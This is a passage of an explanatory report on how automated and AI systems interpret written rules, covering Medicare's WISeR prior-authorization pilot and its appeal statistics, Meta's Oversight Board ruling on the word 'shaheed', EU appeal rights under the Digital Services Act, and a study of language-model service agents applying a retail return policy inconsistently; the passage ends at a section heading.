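A Massachusetts case bears more directly on the wording of the NEH letters. A federal judge ruled that a grant termination clause does not allow agencies to cancel awards for failing to fit new priorities. The administration asked her to suspend the ruling while it appealed, according to Law360's *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*. She refused and criticized the government for deliberately slowing the case, according to Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination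 Ruling*. If the government wins the appeal, agencies will find it easier to defend letters that cite their priorities without explaining how they applied those priorities to each project.

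## Medicare's AI review of treatment requests: appeals that few people make

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for people 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, publishes rules on which treatments it will pay for. Since January 2026, private companies using AI have applied some of those rules to patients in six states. Unlike the humanities grantees, who never saw a definition of DEI, these patients and their doctors can look up the rule behind a refusal, but they are much less likely to learn how the company interpreted it.

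The companies work for a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) plans to run until the end of 2031. WISeR applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, but not to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the plans. Private plans routinely require prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment, but traditional Medicare seldom did. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the pilot one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

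### What the companies review and how they earn money

WISeR operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It began with 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and arthroscopy for knee osteoarthritis. A doctor may treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

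Software can approve a request without human involvement, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the aim is to approve requests automatically "wherever possible". A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Critics doubt how much protection this review gives, because people often go along with a computer's recommendation.

The companies earn money from refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates their payment by taking the average amount Medicare spends on the service in that region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the accuracy and speed of the company's decisions. The penalty for a low quality score is only 5–10%, according to internal CMS records.

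Suppose a company earns $100 per refusal and refuses 100 requests, for a total of $10,000. If it refused 120 and its quality score fell far enough to cut its payment per refusal by 10%, it would earn $90 for each, or $10,800 in total. The penalty alone would not make the extra refusals unprofitable.

CMS has other safeguards. A company gets nothing for a refusal if a resubmission or appeal overturns it, and it bears the cost of processing every resubmission. It can earn only one payment per patient for each service. CMS also audits decisions, and can withhold payment or remove a company from the program. The audits can catch a bad refusal that nobody contests, but the loss of payment after an appeal is a safeguard only if somebody appeals.

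### From "reasonable and necessary" to a decision

The Medicare statute generally bars payment for treatment that is not "reasonable and necessary" to diagnose or treat an illness or injury. CMS makes this standard more concrete in national coverage determinations, which set out when Medicare covers a particular treatment. The regional contractors that process Medicare's bills write local coverage determinations for their own areas. CMS's guide to WISeR lists the billing codes involved and the medical records a doctor must send. All these documents are public. In the last step, the WISeR company's software and clinicians compare the rule with a patient's records.

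Suppose a local rule covers a back injection only after four weeks of "conservative care" have failed. A patient has done exercises at home for six weeks, and the pain has eased slightly. The company might refuse the injection because the doctor's notes omit the exercises, which is a gap in the facts. Or it might refuse because of how it interprets the rule. It could count only supervised physiotherapy as conservative care, or it could accept the exercises but decide that they have not "failed" because they eased the pain slightly. Two companies could decide this request differently under the same published rule.

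CMS maintains that WISeR does not change coverage policy. The written policy is unchanged, but CMS also expects the companies to show that they can "interpret and apply" the coverage criteria. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered a similar point when senators asked whether CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it. The health department, which includes CMS, replied that its notice was only guidance and did not change the coverage requirements.

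GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) rejected that argument in May. It concluded that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the WISeR companies, because the regional contractors must follow the companies' decisions. A new decision-maker with a new method and a financial interest in refusals could change which bills Medicare pays, even if the rules stay the same. GAO did not find that this had happened, because its task was to assess the program's potential effects.

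The ruling did not stop WISeR. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal resolution. The temporary spending law that keeps the program running expires on 11 December 2026.

CMS limits WISeR to services with publicly available coverage criteria, but it has considered expanding the program. A planning document from June 2025 lists possible additions, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and medications without publicly available criteria. A patient denied such a medication would have no published rule to check the decision against.

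### The records that a lawsuit brought out

That planning document became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2026. EFF wanted the companies' contracts, any audits, and any tests of their software for accuracy or bias. It published about 1,000 pages on 8 September, and more than 800 others followed on 27 October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

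Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington, refused more requests than it approved. This high rate does not show how many refusals were wrong, because CMS chose services that it suspected doctors were overusing.

The evidence of delay is clearer. The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but the records show they missed this target for a significant number of requests. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. In an April survey by Washington State's hospital association, 16 hospitals in the state reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two.

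CMS's published response times look much better, ranging from one day to about three. In a June letter released by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress objected that these times seem to cover only the period until the company makes its decision. The doctor must still wait for a tracking number to submit with the bill. One medical provider in Ohio reported waiting more than six weeks for that number.

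Some patients and doctors did not get notice of a decision. CMS wrote to Zyter in February after learning that the company had sent no decision letters in Arizona. In March, CMS complained to Virtix that some of its letters were blank or incomplete, and that its pattern of refusals cast doubt on whether it was following CMS's instructions.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This meant it would not apply the coverage rules during that period. The company blamed changing requirements and CMS's refusal to delay the start.

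Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said had not affected its clinical reviews. The October records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. As Hanson points out, the letters show CMS supervising the companies but do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. EFF says important questions remain about the AI systems themselves.

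### Treatment first, appeal afterwards

If the company refuses a request, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician, which CMS calls a peer-to-peer review. But the same company decides again. The patient can use Medicare's independent appeal system only after having the treatment. The doctor must warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not pay, the regional contractor then refuses the bill, and only that refusal can be appealed. A patient who can't afford to risk paying for a nerve stimulator has no practical way to appeal.

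Appeals were rare in traditional Medicare even before WISeR. In 2022 patients and doctors appealed 6.4% of refused requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF. Private Medicare Advantage plans provide better data on how appeals turn out. In 2024 these plans refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded.

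Insurers had to publish their own figures for the first time in 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. These figures come from a different dataset from the earlier ones, so they don't show that refusals rose or that appeals became less successful. UnitedHealth had the highest refusal rate in Medicare Advantage, at 17%, according to Hughes's *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (2026).

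### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

In 2024, people appealed 115 of every 1,000 refusals and won about 93 of those appeals, or about four in five. That rate can't be applied to all refusals, because the people who appealed were not a random sample. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the overall error rate would still depend mostly on how many of the 885 uncontested refusals were wrong.

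| Share of uncontested refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals per 1,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 9% |
| 10% | 181 | 18% |
| 80.7%, the same as among appeals | 807 | 81% |
| All | 978 | 98% |

The true figure is probably below 81%, because busy doctors have reason to appeal the cases they expect to win. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. A reversal also doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. If the doctor adds a missing scan on appeal, the refusal may have been correct on the original records. To estimate the error rate, independent clinicians would need to review a random sample of all refusals.

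A well-known claim about UnitedHealth has the same problem. A 2023 investigative series by the journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman drew scrutiny to the company's use of algorithms. A Senate subcommittee later investigated UnitedHealthcare and two other large insurers and concluded that more intervention was necessary (Ziegler, 2026). In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving the hospital.

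The complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* alleged that the company relied on these estimates to cut off care and that the algorithm had an error rate of about 90%, a figure based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. But the complaint also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, patients would contest 20 of every 10,000 refusals and win 18. The results of those 20 appeals are very weak evidence about the other 9,980 refusals.

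UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025 the court dismissed several of the claims but let the families proceed with those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether the 90% figure is accurate. If the families' allegation about how few people appeal is accurate, it may matter more than the 90% figure, because the risk of reversal would then do little to deter an insurer from denying care.

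Appeal figures also leave out the treatments that doctors stop requesting or providing. A study in *JAMA*, summarized in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*, compared the WISeR states with the rest of the country over the program's first six months. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but never did were also examined, and they did not decline, which suggests that WISeR caused the drop.

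The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned what the companies wanted to see, or the companies may have fixed their early problems. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary.

### Whether a successful appeal changes the reading

The published data do not show how many appeals dispute medical facts and how many dispute the meaning of a coverage rule. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* notes that insurers do not have to report why they refused a request. A reversal after the doctor supplies a missing physiotherapy record looks the same in the statistics as one in which the reviewer accepts that home exercises count as conservative care, though only the second involves a different reading of the rule.

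The available procedures also differ in whom they help.

| Procedure | Who decides | Who benefits if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmission, with or without a peer-to-peer review | The WISeR company | One patient |
| Appeal of a refused bill | Medicare's appeal bodies | One patient, as a rule |
| Challenge to a local coverage determination | An administrative law judge | Everyone to whom that rule applies |
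| Audit of a company's decisions | CMS | Potentially all of the company's later patients |

A federal regulation, 42 CFR 405.1062, limits what an ordinary appeal can do to a local rule. A judge hearing the appeal must give the rule substantial deference but may decline to follow it and must explain why. That decision applies only to the bill in dispute and sets no precedent. Under a separate procedure, a patient who needs the treatment can challenge the local rule itself. If the judge finds a provision unreasonable, the regional contractor must stop applying it.

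That procedure would not help a patient who thinks the rule is sound but the company has misread it. The patient in the earlier example could win an appeal by arguing that home exercises count as conservative care. The company would lose its payment for that refusal, but nothing in CMS's description of the program requires it to tell its other reviewers about the decision or change its software. It could go on refusing the same request from other patients, much as the Australian welfare department kept averaging income after losing individual appeals.

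CMS's audits are better suited to finding such a misreading, because they check a company's decisions against the coverage criteria whether or not anyone has appealed. Patients and doctors can complain to CMS, but they have no right to start an audit. In June 2026, Democrats in Congress asked CMS for the audit results and for figures on how often a peer-to-peer review reverses a refusal (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

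## Content moderation: appeals that produce published interpretations

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lets users take disputes about its content rules to the Oversight Board, a group of 21 outside experts that publishes its reasoning. These appeals occasionally set a precedent for other users, whereas a Medicare patient who wins an appeal over the meaning of "conservative care" sets none for the next patient with the same argument. Meta is a private organization, but it enforces its rules on billions of posts a day, so even a slight misreading of a rule can lead it to remove a great deal of speech.

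Meta announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. Meta must follow the Board's decision on whether a particular post stays up. It can reject the Board's recommendations about rules and systems, though it must respond to them publicly within 60 days, so a user can win an appeal without the underlying rule changing.

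### From a public rule to a removed post

Meta publishes its rules as Community Standards and gives its human reviewers more detailed internal guidance. The reviewers' decisions help train classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Depending on the estimate, the system leaves the post alone, sends it to a reviewer or removes it. If the post is removed, the user gets a notice and can usually appeal to Meta, and then to the Board.

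A user could miss much of this process, as in the case of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Meta's policy on dangerous organizations and individuals used to ban "praise" of people the company had designated as dangerous, such as members of terrorist groups.

| Step | How Meta treated "shaheed" | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Public rule | Banned praise of designated people | The rule, but not Meta's list of people |
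| Internal guidance | Counted the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on the list, with no exceptions | One example of a banned phrase, which Meta deleted in December 2023 |
| Classifier | Screened Arabic posts for violations | A general account of automated detection |
| Notice | Told the user that the post broke the rules | Since 2024, which specific policy it broke |

A notice naming the policy would not have shown users how Meta interpreted it. The policy had exceptions for reporting on, neutrally discussing or condemning designated people, but Meta did not apply them to "shaheed" and did not say so publicly. A journalist who appealed would naturally have argued that the post was news reporting, which was irrelevant under the internal guidance.

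### The dispute over "shaheed"

Meta reasoned that "martyr" usually has positive connotations in English, so calling a designated person "shaheed" must be praise. It told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It also acknowledged that "martyr" was an inadequate translation and that it was removing posts that didn't praise anyone. Meta began reviewing its approach in 2020 but didn't reach a consensus. In February 2023 it asked the Board for advice, and that request eventually led to a change in its interpretation.

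The Board published its answer, *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, in March 2024. It had gathered evidence that the word can mean bearing witness, can be a first name or surname, and can refer to soldiers, victims of natural disasters and people killed by terrorists. The New Zealand government, for example, used the plural for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shooting.

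Those meanings show that the word is ambiguous, but Meta banned it only in references to designated people, so the Board's examples of such references are more relevant. A government might announce a designated person's death using the customary honorific, or a resident might complain about the state of a road named after such a person. Meta would have removed both posts as praise.

The Board also commissioned an analysis of more than 12,000 public posts after the Hamas-led attacks on Israel in October 2023, and only two of them supported Hamas. This evidence is limited because nearly all the posts described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a designated person or organization, and because the researchers could not see posts that Meta had already removed.

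A minority of the Board disagreed. Some members wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organizations use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others preferred to err on the side of safety as long as nobody had good data on either the harm or the number of wrongful removals. In its submission to the Board, CyberWell, a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, also raised concerns about terrorist propaganda. The majority answered that Meta's other rules would still cover glorification, support and incitement. That answer is persuasive for a post that celebrates an attack, but less so for one in which the honorific is the only praise.

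A majority of the Board recommended that Meta stop treating the word "shaheed" alone as a violation. Meta should remove a post that calls a designated person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or advocacy of doing so), or a reference to a designated event such as a terrorist attack. Even then, the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation should apply. Meta had proposed six signals, but the Board considered some too broad, such as references to military language.

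Meta had also offered a similar-looking alternative that put the burden on the user. A reviewer would first have to establish that a post fitted an exception, and only then check it for praise or violence. Suppose a post gives only a designated person's name, the word "shaheed" and a date of death. Meta would remove it under the alternative, because nothing shows that it is news or neutral discussion, but would leave it up under the Board's version unless another rule prohibits it. The two encodings of "other than a computer program" in the Australian copyright experiment also led to different results because they treated a missing fact differently.

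### What Meta changed

Before accepting the recommendation, Meta gathered real posts from places where people often use the word and examined what reviewers would allow under the three-signal test. In a July 2024 update to *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"*, its public response to the Board, Meta reported that the test caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting speech disproportionately. A little over three months after the Board's opinion, Meta committed to adopting the new reading in full. The change would cover everyone who used the word, including people who had never appealed.

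The Board's data team later found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, 19.5% more posts per day contained "shaheed" in October 2024 to April 2025 than in March to August 2024. The increase is consistent with Meta removing fewer posts, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the new rule from that of events that gave people more reason to use the word.

Better evidence would come from Meta's own error rates. The Board asked Meta to publish how well its classifiers perform on this policy in different languages or regions, and Meta declined. It did start measuring accuracy for different types of violation within the policy, rather than only for the policy as a whole. A low overall error rate can include frequent errors on a single word. Suppose a classifier reviews a million posts, 10,000 of which contain "shaheed". If it wrongly decides half of those but only 2% of the others,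 its overall error rate is still about 2.5%.

Cases brought by users have also changed how Meta interprets its rules. During Iran's 2022 protests, Meta removed a post containing "marg bar Khamenei", a slogan against the country's Supreme Leader that can be translated as "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". The Board held that the protesters were using it as political rhetoric rather than a threat. Meta then allowed such statements in the context of the protests. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's 2025 review of its first five years, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.

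### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

Very few appeals lead to a published decision. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 558,235 appeals in 2024, up 33% on the previous year, and 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. The Board has to choose cases that represent many others, so it is unlikely to pick a user's appeal that makes a good argument about an obscure word.

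Nearly half of the 65 decisions were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta changes its mind after learning that the Board has selected a case. The Board publishes an analysis of the original mistake even if Meta has already put the post back. Meta therefore can't keep the mistake out of public view by conceding it, as the Australian welfare department did when it accepted its defeats over Robodebt.

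Later users can cite a published decision. Under the Oversight Board's charter, earlier decisions are highly persuasive in similar cases, and Meta must consider whether it is feasible to apply a ruling to identical posts in a parallel context. But to change the rule or system behind the mistake, the Board must make a recommendation and Meta must accept it.

The Board's figures on those recommendations need careful reading. Its five-year review credits Meta with implementing 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report had given a similar figure, 74% of 317, but that included work in progress and things Meta said it was already doing. The report's more detailed breakdown, as of August 2025, is less favorable to Meta.

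| Status of recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta reports it as done or existing work, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined it | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 |

Outsiders can therefore verify at least partial implementation for 107 recommendations, or about a third. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), though a response may be a refusal.

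Meta keeps banks of prohibited images and videos. Once a reviewer adds an item, Meta's software can remove every copy, whoever posts it, so one person's misreading may take down thousands of posts. In one of its more useful recommendations, made after a case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia, the Board urged Meta to reassess items whose removal users often appeal successfully. Meta now has a system that detects sudden surges in wrongly matched content so that it can delete the item from the bank. A company using this approach can use a cluster of individual appeals to correct the bank itself, without waiting for the Board to hear a case.

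Critics question how much influence the Board has. The technology newsletter Platformer has described that influence as waning and reported that Meta does not always supply the data the Board needs to check whether the company has followed its recommendations. The Board concedes that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. No other platform has joined it, and it still depends on funding from Meta, which the company has extended through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

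The Board has also been slow to review account bans, which can harm people far more than the loss of one post. Perez's *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026) reports that the Board reviewed Meta's approach to bans for the first time in 2026 and concluded that they lacked due process and clear explanations.

### European rights to reasons and outside review

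Meta created the Board voluntarily, but in the European Union users of most online platforms have a legal right to an explanation and a review of moderation decisions. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. If the rule comes from the platform's own terms, it must also explain why the post breaks them.

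That last duty comes closest to requiring a platform to disclose how it interpreted a rule. If a post was removed over "shaheed", a proper explanation would name the policy and say that Meta regarded the word as praise. However, the act requires only as much precision as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, and platforms that send millions of notices rely heavily on standard wording. Such wording helps users find the rule but may not tell them how it was applied to their post, since a reporter and a recruiter for a terrorist group might receive the same sentence.

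Platforms must also submit their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission, where researchers can compare the grounds given for decisions. An entry records the original decision rather than the result of any later appeal, so the database can't show how often platforms reverse their decisions.

The act also gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. A complaint is more useful if the user can explain what the post meant. Meta began letting users do this in 2023, after the Board recommended it. In February 2024 it received more than 7 million appeals over posts removed as hateful conduct, and 80% of the people appealing chose to add context.

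A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body certified under the act. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them eligible for review (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
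| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Platform supplied no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 |

The centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it could review. The rate was 52% for posts that platforms had removed and 63% for posts they had left up despite a complaint. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so, as with Medicare appeals, these rates don't measure how often moderation decisions in general are wrong.

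The default decisions are a bigger problem for anyone seeking an interpretation, because the user formally wins without anyone examining the post or deciding what the rule means. These decisions made up 72% of the total and mostly concerned suspended accounts. The centre's rulings are also non-binding. By August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the rulings against it that it had responded to, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

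The process can still work well for an individual. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. The complaint fit the centre's role, which is to decide whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions the platform makes for human rights. The Oversight Board can also recommend changing a policy because it restricts too much speech.

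### Language models that read the policy

Platforms are starting to hand this work to language models. In March 2026, Meta announced plans to use more advanced AI for moderation, which it said could work in 98% of the languages people speak online. It began deploying those systems that month, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that others can download and run. A developer gives it a written policy along with each post, and it returns a decision and its reasoning. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model. A conventional classifier learns its interpretation of a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing that interpretation usually means relabelling examples and retraining the classifier. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could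 still be more accurate.

If Meta had used such a model for "shaheed", it could have replaced a line that treated the word as praise with the Board's three signals. It could then have run the same stored posts through both versions and given its staff only those where the results differed. People would still have had to judge which results were right, but they could have seen the effect of the new reading much sooner. Meta could also have used the comparison to find posts it had wrongly removed and restore them without waiting for appeals.

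Users would benefit less if the platform didn't show them the text it gave the model. A company could publish a short rule and give the model a much longer internal version, as Meta did with its human reviewers. In a 2025 case, the Oversight Board found that Meta's internal criteria for identifying hate groups' symbols were much broader than its public explanation.

Even a fully published policy may not include the interpretation a model applies. If the text only bans "praise", the model has to decide whether an honorific counts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which different models applied incompatible definitions of "hate speech" in moderation. A platform could therefore change its interpretation by switching models without editing its policy, which would leave users with no amendment to object to.

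A written rationale could expose that choice. If the model wrote that "shaheed" is always a positive description, an Arabic speaker would know what to dispute. But the platform would have to pass the rationale on to the user, and the model's stated reasons may not be reliable.

More consistent decisions are not necessarily better. Meta's old treatment of "shaheed" was highly consistent, and the company even used the same example of a banned phrase across languages, translating "martyr" as "shaheed" in Arabic. A model that considers context could recognize the complaint about the road and leave it up. But it might also treat two similar posts differently, and users would then no longer have a single reading to challenge, as they did under the blanket ban.

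The Board's co-chairs think the new systems could bring better explanations and fewer wrongful removals if they meet Meta's goals. But Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humor and coded language. They want Meta to publish its test results and run regular audits based on the systems' actual performance. Meta has since given the Board early, confidential access to its new enforcement system. In October 2026, the Board published *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which asks for public comments on how platforms should explain these decisions to users and handle their appeals.

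## Retail service agents: the same return policy, different outcomes

An AI agent's reading of a policy can vary from one customer to the next, unlike Meta's blanket ban on "shaheed". Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *DRIP-R* by giving four language models the same return policy and the same 400 requests. All four models chose the same outcome for only 4.2% of the requests. Running one model again on the same request often changed the outcome too.

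The experiment used Amazon's published return policy and simulated customers. Two of the five researchers work at Amazon, but the team did not test the company's own service agent.

### Building requests that the policy does not settle

The researchers had a language model look for ambiguities in the policy, and two experts checked each one. They call a clause ambiguous if it has more than one valid interpretation, so the term also covers vague clauses. One clause allows returns of goods in "original or unused condition" without defining either word. Another lists requirements such as tags, hygiene seals and the manufacturer's packaging, but leaves unclear whether missing one of them rules out a refund or only reduces it. A third is an instruction not to combine items from different orders, with no stated consequence for doing so.

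A second model wrote 500 return requests that depended on such clauses. The researchers narrowed these to 40 and paired each with ten customer personas, which specified details such as age, income, personality and way of speaking. Four models each acted as the service agent in all 400 resulting scenarios, which produced 1,600 conversations. Three of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b) and the fourth was Qwen3.6, a smaller open model. GPT-4o-mini played every customer.

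The agent could look up the order and had instructions to collect the relevant facts before deciding. A conversation could end in seven ways: a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, escalation to a human, or the customer giving up. Full refunds made up 34% of outcomes, refusals 18% and escalations 16%.

### One request, four defensible outcomes

In one of the requests, a customer wants to return three items that arrived 11 days ago. The customer has tested the headphones for about two hours and used the wall adapter once, but has not opened the laptop cover. Nothing is damaged, and all the packaging is intact. But the customer has returned several other items recently, and Amazon has sent a warning about "abuse of the return service". An agent could defend at least four outcomes.

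| Outcome | Reading behind it |
|---|---|
| Full refund | Goods with no wear and all their packaging are in "original" condition, even if the customer has tried them |
| Refund for the laptop cover only | Two hours of listening and one charge count as use, so only the cover qualifies |
| Refusal | Returning three more items after a warning is abuse |
| Escalation to a human | The policy sets no threshold for abuse, so an employee should decide |

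The first two readings differ over "original or unused", and the third depends on a different word. Like the shoe buyer, a customer refused without an explanation would not know which reading to dispute.

### How often the agents agreed

All four models chose the same outcome in about 17 of the 400 scenarios, and all four chose different outcomes in about 53 (13.3%). The researchers also ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios and compared the runs in pairs. The paired runs gave the same outcome 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 28.6% of the time for gpt-oss-120b.

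Borkakoty and colleagues compare these figures with the 4.2% and conclude that models differ from one another more than they differ from themselves. That comparison needs care because four agents are much less likely to all match than two. If each agent chose between refund and refusal by coin toss, any two would agree half the time, but all four only one time in eight. The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison that uses pairs throughout.

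| Pair | Same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6 with itself | 46.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with Qwen3.6 | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 with itself | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b with itself | 28.6% |
| Models from different developers, on average | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 | 21.1% |

On average, a model still matches itself more often than it matches another model, but most of the difference comes from GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6. With gpt-oss-120b, a customer who restarted the chat would be almost as likely to get a different outcome as one who went to a shop using another model. For rough comparison, two agents that ignored the request and picked outcomes at random, in the proportions the four models produced overall, would agree about 20% of the time.

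GPT-5 scored best on most measures of conversation but was about half as consistent as GPT-4.1. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may be more consistent, but these results give no reason to assume that a more capable agent will be more consistent.

Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, whose replies also changed from run to run, so the agent may have been working from different facts. Replaying identical customer messages would separate this effect from differences in how the agent read the policy, but the researchers leave that for later work.

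The outcome labels are also imprecise. In one conversation the agent accepted the return of some makeup-remover cloths, refused a mirror and a foundation, and recorded the result as a full refund. Another agent could do the same and call it a partial refund, which would count as a disagreement. In a smaller test the researchers ran with airline rules drawn from Ryanair's policies, GPT-5's outcome varied between runs in 46 of 100 scenarios. That fell to 23 after they merged labels that meant nearly the same thing. They don't report merging labels for the retail results. Agreement rates also don't show how widely the outcomes vary, which entropy can measure.

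### Whether the policy or the model is the source

Expert annotators read ten of the tasks alongside the policy, without seeing any model's answers, and marked every outcome that a service agent might plausibly choose. They found three to five plausible outcomes for each task, and in nine of the ten tasks they disagreed about whether at least one outcome was plausible. If informed people disagree about what a policy permits, a flaw specific to language models probably does not fully explain why the models disagree.

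Unlike the agents, the annotators listed acceptable outcomes without having to choose one, and they were not asked to judge the same task again a week later. Their disagreement therefore helps explain why two models differ, but not why one model reaches different outcomes on the same task. An unclear policy makes several outcomes defensible, and the researchers used a setting that adds some randomness to the model's choice of words, so chance can affect which outcome a customer gets. An employee who had settled on a meaning of "unused" might apply it all day, but the experiment can't confirm that because no human service staff handled the same conversations.

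The headline figures also describe cases chosen to be hard. The researchers ran one model three times on each of 60 shortlisted tasks. They kept all 35 tasks on which its answers varied and only five of the 25 on which they did not. Most real returns are probably simpler, so a shop could not use the 4.2% to estimate how often its own agents would disagree. The figures also come from only 40 tasks, all built on one company's policy, and could shift considerably under another shop's rules.

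The researchers tested whether clearer wording would help by giving the agents a definite rule for each ambiguity in 80 scenarios. Policy adherence, which a judging model scored from 1 to 5, rose by 0.26 points. Adding the rules to the policy worked better than putting them in the agent's prompt as fixed constraints. Those constraints sometimes forced outcomes that contradicted the agent's own reasoning. This result is encouraging for customers because a shop can publish its policy more readily than its prompt.

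The test did not measure whether the agents then reached the same outcomes. Part of the improvement may be an artifact of the test, because a judge can more easily find support for a decision in a text that settles the question. Someone still has to choose the definite rule. Defining "unused" as "with the seal intact" would make decisions more uniform, but it would also prevent a customer from returning a lamp after breaking the seal and finding that it didn't work.

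The judging model, GPT-5.4, came within one point of human scores 84% of the time, and two other judges ranked the agents in the same order. Its scores measure whether the policy supports a decision, not whether the decision is correct. Final outcomes from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored about the same, at 3.81 and 3.78, although the two models agreed in only about a fifth of the scenarios tested. A manager who reviewed one agent's transcripts could therefore find most of its decisions reasonable without learning that another run would have produced different ones. The manager would have to run the same cases more than once to find out.

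### The customer's personality and the agent's manner

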